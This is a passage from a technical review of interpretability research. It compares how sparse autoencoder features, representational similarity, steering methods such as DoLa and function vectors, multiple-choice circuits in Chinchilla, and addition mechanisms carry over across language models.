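A simpler comparison exposed a problem with all of these results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both had about 32,000 features and saw the same data in the same order, differing only in the random seeds that set their starting weights.

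SAE features were matched one to one, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the figure was 30%.

In a space with 768 dimensions, as in Pythia-160M, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, and even the best of 32,000 random candidates would rarely exceed 0.2. Real features are not spread evenly over the space, so the true baseline may be somewhat higher, but chance is very unlikely to account for much of the 42% at this threshold.

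Even among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were hard to interpret, but one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite accurately where it would activate. Its closest match in another SAE responded to single characters or short strings inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A single SAE can therefore miss features that researchers would consider meaningful.

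Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the many local optima in SAE training, solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. In their experiments, disagreement grew with the number of features and the number active at once, and fell with longer training. ReLU SAEs agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had reported more than 90% overlap.

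Very small SAEs can be much more stable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applies a similar test to an SAE with only 15 features, trained on a reasoning model, and reports that 93.3% of features matched on average across five seeds. But so few features can capture only broad categories, so an SAE this small couldn't find something as specific as a legal abbreviation.

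The amount of training data also affects which features SAEs learn. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on smaller samples of activations from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well, but under the same strict definition of a shared feature, only 2% of features matched for one kind of TopK SAE. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. For ReLU SAEs, the match rate rose from 28% to 47%.

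These figures may even be too high. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of features, this would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same weights. SAEs trained from different seeds could therefore match less closely.

The examples also show why a match needs a similarity threshold. At 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of the TopK features, but most of these partners were only moderately similar. In one moderately similar pair from a ReLU SAE, one feature responded to medical words and the other to mathematical expressions, code and lists.

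### Separating the tool from the model

As with circuits, researchers need to know how much results vary within one model before they compare two models. If two SAEs trained on the same model share only 30% of their features, and SAEs trained on different models share 25%, most of the mismatch in the second case could come from the SAEs rather than from differences between the models.

The table lists what changed in each comparison alongside the match rates. The rates come from different methods, so they are not directly comparable.

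| Study | What changed | What was matched | Share matched | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Seed of the model | Neurons | 1.23% to 4.16% | Rotated layer, subtracted before counting |
| Lan and colleagues | Size or version of the model | SAE features | About 20% of pairs kept | Geometry score of 0.009, against 0.70 for the best Gemma 2 pair |
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed of the SAE | SAE features | 30% to 42% | Close to zero for random directions |
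| Ghosh and colleagues | Data for the SAE (5 to 50 million tokens, against 500 million) | SAE features | 2% to 47% | Close to zero for random directions |

The way SAEs are trained can also create agreement between their features. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. They suspected that this had helped another study match features between neighbouring Gemma layers. Lan and colleagues also used Gemma Scope SAEs to compare two sizes of Gemma 2, but the shared seed may matter less there because the two models' activation vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Researchers could check this by retraining one of the SAEs from another seed.

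The results of Lan and colleagues and of Paulo and Belrose may still be compatible. Two SAEs can describe the same region of activation space with different features, much as one map can use north and east as its axes and another north-east and north-west. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lie in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly. They all found the same plane, but found the same features within it only about a quarter of the time.

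In the same study, Ghosh and colleagues find that the unstable features in real SAEs contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in regions that recur across seeds. This makes the disagreement less worrying for claims about a model's overall representation, but it remains a problem for anyone trying to find a particular feature again in a second model. The Supreme Court feature is also hard to dismiss as an arbitrary choice of axis, because its meaning was so specific and predictable.

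A crosscoder removes the need to match two dictionaries, but its features still depend on the random weights it starts from. A second training run might divide the features differently or classify some shared features as belonging to one model. A claim that only one of two models has a feature would be more convincing if it held across several training runs.

### Similar representations in 16 models

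Researchers can compare activations directly, without dictionaries. Much of this work concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models improve and grow, their representations become more alike, even if their designs and training data differ, because they converge on the same statistical model of reality.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 models from eight families on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the prompt and measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA):

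CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

The matrices *X* and *Y* contain the two models' activations, with one row per question and the average of each column subtracted. The bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when questions that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. Because it depends on these relations between questions, it can compare models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions, and rotating the activations doesn't change it.

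Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first tell, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 for the layers before this point (pre-decision) and 0.274 for the layers after it (post-decision). These averages cover all 91 pairs of 14 models, since the researchers tested the two largest models separately. CKA fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of the pairs. Usama and Chang conclude that models represent the input in similar ways but differ in how they produce an answer.

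One of their controls makes the first half of this conclusion doubtful. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, only slightly below the 0.875 for pre-decision layers, while trained models averaged 0.612 in the same comparison. High similarity therefore doesn't require the models to have learned anything. This is probably because even random layers preserve simple properties of a prompt, such as which words it contains, so questions that are similar at the input remain similar several layers later.

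The CKA of 0.274 after the decision point is also uncertain, because Usama and Chang separately report 0.917 for "deep layers" and do not explain how the two figures fit together. The division at the decision point is also less clear than the name suggests, because a probe may detect that a question is easy long before the model has settled on an answer.

They present their results as limiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis rather than refuting it. Similarity was higher on questions that few models answered correctly (0.897) than on those that most did (0.830), the reverse of what they expected from the hypothesis. Mathematics did show the expected pattern, with similarity of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. But the hypothesis is mainly about what happens as models improve, so comparing easy and hard questions tests it only indirectly. The higher similarity of untrained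 models challenges the hypothesis more directly, because it suggests that training made these models less similar.

Similar activations also don't always have similar effects. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger test, so whatever the models shared here had little influence on their answers.

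Usama and Chang nevertheless infer that findings about early processing, such as induction heads and factual recall, should carry over between architectures, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. They did not look for any of these mechanisms in their models. The untrained models are a strong reason to doubt the inference, since they had high CKA but no learned circuits. Other results in this report don't fully fit it either. Factual recall counts as early processing, yet early attention seems to matter more for it in Qwen than in Llama. Name-mover heads act near the end of GPT-2 small's circuit, yet Tigges and colleagues found heads with the same role in Pythia.

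Researchers could test whether high CKA indicates a shared mechanism by searching for the same mechanism in pairs of models with high and low CKA. If CKA predicted which pairs shared it, a quick comparison of activations could help decide where a finding is likely to hold. Until someone shows this, a high score is evidence that two models organise inputs in similar ways, but not that they process them with the same circuit.

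## Steering methods tested on 36 models

Researchers often turn an interpretability finding into a way of controlling a model. For example, if a few attention heads carry the information about which task the model should do, then adding their output while the model processes another prompt should make it do that task. Most such steering methods start from experiments on a handful of models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three of these methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with roughly 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models come from eight developers, and the paper counts each generation, such as Llama 1 and Llama 2, as a separate family.

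### How DoLa contrasts layers

DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) is meant to make a model's answers more factual. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) based it on an observation in the 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Llama 1. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. When the model named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, but its predictions for words such as "was", and for words copied from the question, had settled by the middle layers. This suggested that late layers add factual knowledge, so DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises in the later layers.

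Let *q*_N be the model's ordinary output probabilities and *q*ⱼ the logit lens probabilities at layer *j*. For each new token, DoLa picks the layer *M*, from a set of candidates, whose probabilities differ most from *q*_N. It then scores every token *x* by

*F*(*x*) = log(*q*_N(*x*) / *q*_M(*x*)), if *q*_N(*x*) ≥ *α* · max *q*_N

and excludes tokens below the threshold, which the model considers implausible. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

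Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Washington State. With invented numbers, "Seattle" might have a probability of 0.30 at both layer *M* and the final layer, while "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The ordinary model would answer "Seattle". DoLa gives "Seattle" a score of log 1 = 0 and "Olympia" a score of log 5 ≈ 1.6, so it answers "Olympia". The method therefore depends on correct answers gaining more probability between the two layers than incorrect ones.

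### DoLa outside Llama 1

Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models, using two tests. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model gives the single correct option the highest probability, and MC2 is the share of probability it gives to all true options. In FACTOR, the model must pick the factually correct continuation of a news text. The table shows scores without and with DoLa, using the DoLa settings that gave each model its best MC1 or FACTOR score.

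| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.26 → 0.32 | 0.41 → 0.52 | 58% → 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.43 → 0.44 | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.49 → 0.49 | 76% → 76% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.52 | 51% → 48% |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 76% → 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 67% → 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 69% → 68% |
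| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.54 | 83% → 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.35 → 0.35 | 0.56 → 0.56 | 85% → 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 → 0.39 | 0.63 → 0.46 | 82% → 82% |

Only Llama 1 7B, the model that inspired the method, improved clearly on both tests. Pythia improved on TruthfulQA but got worse on FACTOR, and Qwen 2 72B scored much lower on TruthfulQA. An appendix gives a lower MC1 baseline for Qwen 2 7B (0.355), which would turn its small loss into a gain, but that number is identical to one of the model's DoLa results, so it is probably a copying error.

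To find out why DoLa did so little, Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through the layers. Both stayed low and then shot up at the same layer. The formula shows why this is a problem. For a correct token *c* and a wrong token *w*,

*F*(*c*) − *F*(*w*) = log(*q*_N(*c*) / *q*_N(*w*)) − log(*q*_M(*c*) / *q*_M(*w*))

The first term is the model's ordinary preference. If layer *M* gives both tokens about the same low probability, the second term is close to zero and DoLa leaves the ranking as it was. This fits the unchanged scores of Llama 3 8B, Mistral and OLMo well, but it does not explain the losses in Qwen. The explanation is also incomplete because Da Silva and colleagues appear to describe this pattern in all ten models, including the two that DoLa helped on TruthfulQA.

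It also explains DoLa's results better than it explains how models recall facts. The logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable in the model's output vocabulary, but the model may have the information earlier in another form. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the lens with steering on 12 simple tasks in six models. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, the lens found almost no correct answers at any layer, yet steering could get the model to produce them. In five of those ten, a small trained classifier could read the answer from the activations. A late jump in the lens is therefore compatible with the tracing results that place factual recall in earlier layers.

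### The scoring error in the original results

Chuang and colleagues scored each answer option by adding up *F* over its tokens, as if *F* were a log-probability. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so adding one for an extra token can't raise an option's score. But Da Silva and colleagues found that the values of *F* were positive, so every extra token raised the score. This gave longer options an unfair advantage, and in some TruthfulQA questions the correct option is the longest.

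They demonstrated the problem by adding a constant to Llama 1 7B's ordinary output scores, without comparing any layers. This raised MC2 from 0.41 to 0.62, the same score DoLa achieved when they computed it the original way. Applying the softmax first removes the error. DoLa's MC2 was then 0.52 at the setting with the best MC1, and at most 0.56 at any setting they tried. Chuang and colleagues had reported 0.64.

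DoLa still raised MC1 from 0.26 to 0.32 after the correction, and Da Silva and colleagues describe the remaining improvement as substantial. But the gain looks fragile in their search over settings. With *α* at 0.1, the value in the original work, corrected DoLa scored 0.255, about the same as the model without it. It reached 0.32 only with *α* at zero, which switches off the plausibility threshold. They also chose *α* using the MC1 score itself, which favours DoLa.

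Even in the original study, Chuang and colleagues reported a large MC1 gain only for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 model. Scores for the three larger Llama 1 models changed by +0.6, −1.2 and +0.3 percentage points.

The better evidence for DoLa comes from questions that the models answered in their own words. With DoLa, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 26.9% to 40.8% in the smallest model and from 34.8% to 49.2% in the largest. The length error affects only the scoring of fixed options, not these results. Da Silva and colleagues could not repeat this test because it relied on a GPT-3-based judge that OpenAI no longer offered. DoLa might therefore still help other model families with open-ended answers.

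### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods concern learning from examples in the prompt. For example, researchers can use them to extract the instruction to give opposites from the model's activations on "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" and insert it into a prompt that contains only "big:".

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, build a function vector from attention heads. They first run the model on prompts whose answers are shuffled, so that the examples no longer reveal the task. They then replace one head's output with its average over correct prompts and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. The heads with the largest average effect across all tasks form a set *A*. The function vector for a task *t* is the sum

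*v*ₜ = Σ *ā*ᵢ, over the heads *i* in *A*

where *ā*ᵢ is the average output of head *i* at the last token of correct prompts for that task. To steer, they add the vector to the activation *h* at one layer: *h* ← *h* + *λv*ₜ, with the strength *λ* at 1. The method assumes that a small set of heads carries the description of the task.

The GPT-J vector used 10 of the model's 448 heads. Across six tasks, it raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only questions that GPT-J answered correctly when given ten examples. In Llama 2 70B, a vector using 100 heads raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. Averaging the whole layer's activation instead of selecting heads reached only 9.5% in GPT-J, so the choice of heads mattered there.

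Hendel and colleagues proposed task vectors in 2023. A task vector is the activation at one layer after the model has read the examples, *v*ₜ = *h*(examples), so the method does not select heads. The vector replaces the activation in the new prompt, *h* ← *v*ₜ. The method assumes that by some layer the model has compressed the examples into a single activation that later layers can use to do the task.

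### How much of the task the vectors recovered

Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks: opposites, past tenses, capital cities, and translation in both directions between English and four other languages. They divided a model's accuracy with the vector by its accuracy with five examples in the prompt. For function vectors, they tried every layer, eight head counts from 2 to 1,024, and eight strengths from 0.5 to 64. The default version kept the strength at 1 and used only small head counts. For task vectors, they varied only the layer and left out Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 for technical reasons.

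| Share of model-task pairs that recover at least… | 50% of five-example accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The figures from the settings search are probably somewhat too high, because Da Silva and colleagues seem to have chosen the best settings on the same word pairs they used for the final score. A 32-layer model has about 2,000 combinations of layer, strength and number of heads. Function vectors also had far more settings to choose from than task vectors, so the table can't show which method is better.

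Their main conclusion, that neither method generalizes, relies on the 90% mark, a stricter standard than the original results met. Todd and colleagues developed their method on GPT-J, which recovered 57.5% on average by a similar measure, so it would have missed the 90% mark too. The 50% mark is a fairer comparison, and the default recipe still missed it in more than half the cases.

Results varied across model families and sizes with little pattern. Function vectors worked fairly well in OLMo 2, but their results were mixed in Gemma 2 and especially poor in its 27-billion-parameter version. Task vectors recovered performance on all tasks in GPT-J but failed on many in Qwen 2 7B. They worked decently in all seven models tested with at least 13 billion parameters. Further training to follow instructions tended to help function vectors and harm task vectors. In many models, function vectors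 worked poorly for translation out of English.

Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern linking the results to the models' designs, including depth, vocabulary size and the number of key-value heads. As with Pythia and Qwen2.5, differences in training could hide the effect of any one design choice.

### Does steerability belong to the dataset or the model?

An earlier comparison, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), found more agreement between models. It studied contrastive activation addition, which averages the difference between a model's activations on answers that show a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and on answers that do not. Adding this average to the model's activations should make the behaviour more likely.

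They defined steerability as the slope of a line that plots the score of the desired answer minus that of the undesired one against the strength of the vector. If each unit of strength adds 2 to this difference, steerability is 2. A negative value means that the vector shifts the model toward the undesired answer. They measured steerability on 40 datasets in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

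The datasets ranked similarly by steerability in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The correlation fell to 0.59 when the prompts differed from those used to build the vectors. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from two models, and a rank correlation doesn't measure whether one model is easier to steer overall. The correlation could be high even if steering worked twice as well in Llama on every dataset.

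This result is compatible with the failures that Da Silva and colleagues report. The same behaviours can be easier to steer in two models even if the models need different settings. Tan and colleagues chose a layer for each model (13 in Llama and 21 in Qwen) and used it for all datasets, because the best layer barely varied between datasets. For function vectors and task vectors, the best layer varied widely across models and tasks. Contrastive activation addition may be less sensitive to the layer.

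Steering was unreliable on individual inputs in both models. In several datasets, it moved the model away from the desired answer on nearly half the inputs. Its effect also depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they built the vectors.

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why steering works better on some datasets than others. Steering worked better when the differences between positive and negative activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations overlapped little. If the differences point in many directions, their average represents none of them well. Braun (2025) argues in a longer thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that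 a single straight direction is often too simple an approximation of the behaviour. Both works tested only Llama 2 7B.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models from the Llama, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, using 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖*μ*‖² / (Tr *Σ*₊ + Tr *Σ*₋)

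where *μ* is the steering vector and the traces add up how much the positive and negative activations each vary. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in every model. After they removed the average differences between datasets, the correlation across all the models was still 0.74. The ratio therefore also picks up differences between layers or models on the same dataset, which a pure dataset effect would not produce.

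This is one of the better results for transfer across families, though it transfers as a way of predicting whether steering will work. A researcher with a new model can calculate the ratio before trying to steer. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only multiple-choice questions and one way of building vectors, and they note that the correlation does not show that separation causes steering to work.

Nadaf's results suggest that how well steering works depends on both the task and the model. He built function vectors more simply than Todd and colleagues, by subtracting the average activation without examples from the average with examples. He tested base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and reports results for the best layer and strength. Forming the past tense worked in all six models, with accuracy between 82% and 98%. But naming the category a word belongs to, such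 as "animal" for "dog", worked 90% of the time in the base Gemma and 9% in the base Llama. Accuracy at putting a word in capitals was 41% to 87% in Llama and Gemma but at most 9% in Mistral.

Nadaf also found that steering worked best on tasks the model could already partly do without examples (*r* between 0.72 and 0.87). Some apparent differences in how well steering works across models may therefore be differences in the models' ability at the task. Differences in ability are less likely to explain the failures in *Steering off Course*, because its scores are relative to what each model achieves with examples.

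### Did the mechanism fail, or the recipe?

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind all three methods are flawed. For DoLa, this conclusion is reasonable on multiple-choice questions, because changing the layers and the threshold made little difference in most models and the pattern the method relies on did not appear.

For function vectors, the conclusion seems too strong. The share of pairs that recovered half of five-example accuracy rose from 47% to 76% after a search over strengths and numbers of heads, so many of the original failures came from the settings. A strength of 1 can also be a larger intervention in one model than in another. If the vector is a tenth as long as the activation it is added to in one model and half as long in another, the change is five times as large relative to the activation in the second model.

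The number of heads used to build the vector is more direct evidence about the mechanism. When naming capital cities, GPT-J came close to its best performance with 2 of its 448 heads. Mistral v0.3 7B showed no effect until the vector included 128 of its 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Da Silva and colleagues treat this as evidence against the idea that a small set of heads carries the task in Mistral. On average, though, steering worked best with relatively few heads for translation into English and for the grammar and fact tasks.

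Mistral's result could also come from how the method ranks heads. Todd and colleagues rank them by their average effect across all tasks. If a model uses a different small set of heads for each task, the heads for capital cities could rank low, and a vector would include them only if it used many heads. The effects of individual heads did vary from task to task in Llama 3.1 8B, unlike in GPT-J. Ranking the heads separately for each task, and comparing the top heads with the same number chosen at random, would help decide between these explanations.

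Even a proper search tests only whether the vector is *sufficient* to trigger the task. A model might depend on a few heads to read the examples but also need the examples' format, which the bare prompt lacks. Steering would then fail even though the mechanism is present. Yin and Steinhardt ablated the heads while the examples were in the prompt, which tests whether the model needs those heads.

Successful steering is also ambiguous, because it may work through different mechanisms in different model families. After steering, Nadaf applied the logit lens to tasks whose answers the lens had previously been unable to read. In Mistral, the correct answer was now often readable in the intermediate layers. In Llama and Gemma, the readings changed very little, though steering worked just as well.

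Transferring a steering vector to another model is harder than using the same method to make a new one there, because each model has its own coordinates. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that even between two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning vectors trained on the chat version gave the base version only 28% of the gain it got from its own vectors.

Anyone who wants to steer a new model will therefore usually have to search again. For function vectors, the search took Da Silva and colleagues about two hours of computing per task for a small model and six and a half for a large one. It also requires examples with known answers, and putting five such examples in the prompt usually worked better than using the vector.

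## From small models to 70 billion parameters and mixtures of experts

Most of the circuits described so far come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

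### How Chinchilla picks a letter

Lieberum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from MMLU on six topics where Chinchilla did particularly well. Each prompt listed four options labelled A to D and ended with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. Chinchilla has to identify the correct option and then produce its letter, and the researchers mainly studied the second step.

They first looked for components that affect the output directly. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, which the model scales and converts into token scores at the end. The direct contribution of a component with output *f* is therefore

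Δ = *W*_U *f* / *r*

where *W*_U converts activations into token scores and *r* is the scaling factor. A single run gives this figure for every component, so the method stays cheap in a large model. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of all the positive contributions to the correct letter. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another, Chinchilla mostly gave the correct letter for the first question.

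Attention patterns and further patching suggested how the heads work together:

1. At the last token, content gatherer heads attend to the text of the correct option and copy information about it.
2. Correct letter heads use this information to attend to that option's label, and they raise the label's score.
3. Amplification heads, late in the model, probably strengthen the result.

Other components were less general. Some heads mostly attended to one fixed letter regardless of the correct answer, and most of the 13 MLPs helped only when one or two particular letters were correct.

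The methods from small models worked at 70 billion parameters, though they did not always give the same results. When Lieberum and colleagues patched the two components with the largest direct contributions, the effects were much smaller than those contributions, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. Later components may have compensated, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

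### What happened when the labels changed

A correct letter head compares a query at the last token with a key at each label. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance on MMLU. They suspected that the three dimensions encode an option's place in the list, such as "second item", and tested this by changing the prompts.

Changing the punctuation between options or removing the introduction made no significant difference. But when random capitals such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, patching the heads' attention recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads appear to use both an option's place in the list and the identity of the familiar letters. In this case, the methods worked on a much larger model,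 but the resulting explanation only partly applied to new prompts in that model.

### A task the smaller Chinchillas could not do

Lieberum and colleagues needed the large model because the smaller ones failed at multiple-choice questions. With five example questions in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter version chose the correct letter 68% of the time. The versions with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters scored 26% and 25%, no better than guessing. The smaller models also failed questions that required no knowledge, such as which option matched a given word fragment. They could produce one of the letters A, B, C or D as an answer, but could not reliably select the correct one.

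This mechanism probably does not require tens of billions of parameters. Lieberum and colleagues thought it likely that Chinchilla needed that many only because multiple-choice questions were rare in its training data, and evidence from newer models supports this explanation. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studied multiple-choice answering in a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 8 billion.

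They trained probes to read the winning option from the activations, then reassigned the letters without changing the order of the options. Just after the last option, the probes could still read the winning option's position, but not its new letter. Close to the answer, they could read the letter but no longer the position. Both models therefore seem to choose an option first and attach its letter later, the same order as in Chinchilla.

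The probes show the order of the steps but not which heads carry them out. There is some evidence about the heads. According to Wong and colleagues, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found that heads in the middle layers help predict the letter, and Chinchilla's most influential correct letter head is in layer 40 of 80. Model families may differ more in how they represent the labels. Reassigning the letters substantially changed how Qwen represented the labels, whereas Llama's representations mostly followed the order of the list.

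### Addition in models of different sizes

Addition allows a wider comparison because much smaller models can do it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that all three models represent a number *a* approximately as

*h* = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

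where *C* is a matrix fitted to the model. The first entry grows steadily with the number, and each *T* adds a circle on which numbers repeat after *T* steps. On the circle with period 10, for example, 6, 16 and 26 share a position. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the combined shape a helix.

To add two numbers, a model can add their angles on each circle, like moving the hand of a clock. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move both helices to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Patching in the fitted helix for one number raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the model's real activation and 3.1 for a polynomial fit, which is good evidence for the representation. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. The helix of the sum also had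 less causal effect in Llama than in the other two models.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes the individual neurons that language models use for arithmetic, mainly in Llama 3 8B. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late MLP layer were enough for each of the four basic operations. Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule, or heuristic. One responds to subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of those answers. Others respond to particular final digits, or to numbers that leave a certain remainder when divided by 5.

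Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of these neurons to such rules. Disabling the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced it less on other problems. They conclude that models combine many partial rules, rather than having memorised the answers or learned a general algorithm.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced its MLP neurons with 30 million learned features and traced how the features affect one another on a given prompt. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) summarises their result for addition as two pathways, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. Some features work like entries in a lookup table. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language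 Model* describes one that responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

### Working out 36 + 59

The table applies each account to the same sum. The neurons in the second row are invented examples of the kinds Nikankin and colleagues found.

| Account | How the model reaches 95 |
|---|---|
| Helix | On the circle with period 10, the angles are 216° and 324°. They add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, the position of 95. |
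| Heuristics | One neuron raises the scores of all answers from 90 to 100, another raises those ending in 5, and a third raises those divisible by 5. Only 95 gets a boost from all three. |
| Two pathways | One pathway puts the answer somewhere in the nineties. The other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to promote answers ending in 5. |

The helix needs several circles because no single circle identifies a number reliably. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, which makes the last digit clear but leaves the rest of the number unknown. The entry that grows steadily with the number separates 95 from 195, which share a position on every circle.

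All three accounts combine a rough estimate with exact information about the last digit. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had described a similar division between slow and fast waves. Slow waves, like the circle with period 100, give the answer's approximate size, and fast waves give properties such as whether it is even.

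### One mechanism or several

The helix and the heuristics are probably two descriptions of largely the same mechanism. Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models cannot explain the different conclusions. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the activity of important neurons in GPT-J rises and falls with the same periods as the helix. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves, they kept about 75% of the performance. A neuron that responds only at the peak of a wave with period 10 would seem to follow a rule about the last digit.

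The disagreement is over how the pieces combine. A true clock algorithm would add the angles by the same rule for every pair of numbers, but Nikankin and colleagues found that some neurons miss cases their rule should cover. They also think the periodic features that Zhou and colleagues described are only part of the mechanism, because many other kinds of features and rules contribute to the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not isolate the addition step, so many imperfect neurons might jointly build the helix that represents the sum without any component carrying out a general rule.

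The models may also use their components differently. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fast waves mainly to attention, whereas GPT-J constructs the answer mainly in its MLPs. Zhou and colleagues analysed a GPT-2 model with extra training on arithmetic, which may explain the difference.

The resemblance in Haiku is suggestive, but Haiku's weights are not public, so researchers outside Anthropic cannot check whether it has the same circles. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they present the successes. Their results are therefore better evidence that a mechanism exists in Haiku than that Haiku always uses it.

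Comparisons within the Llama family give more direct evidence across sizes. Nikankin and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama 3 70B and found much the same pattern as in the 8B model. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports similar trends in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, including for sums written as code or word problems.

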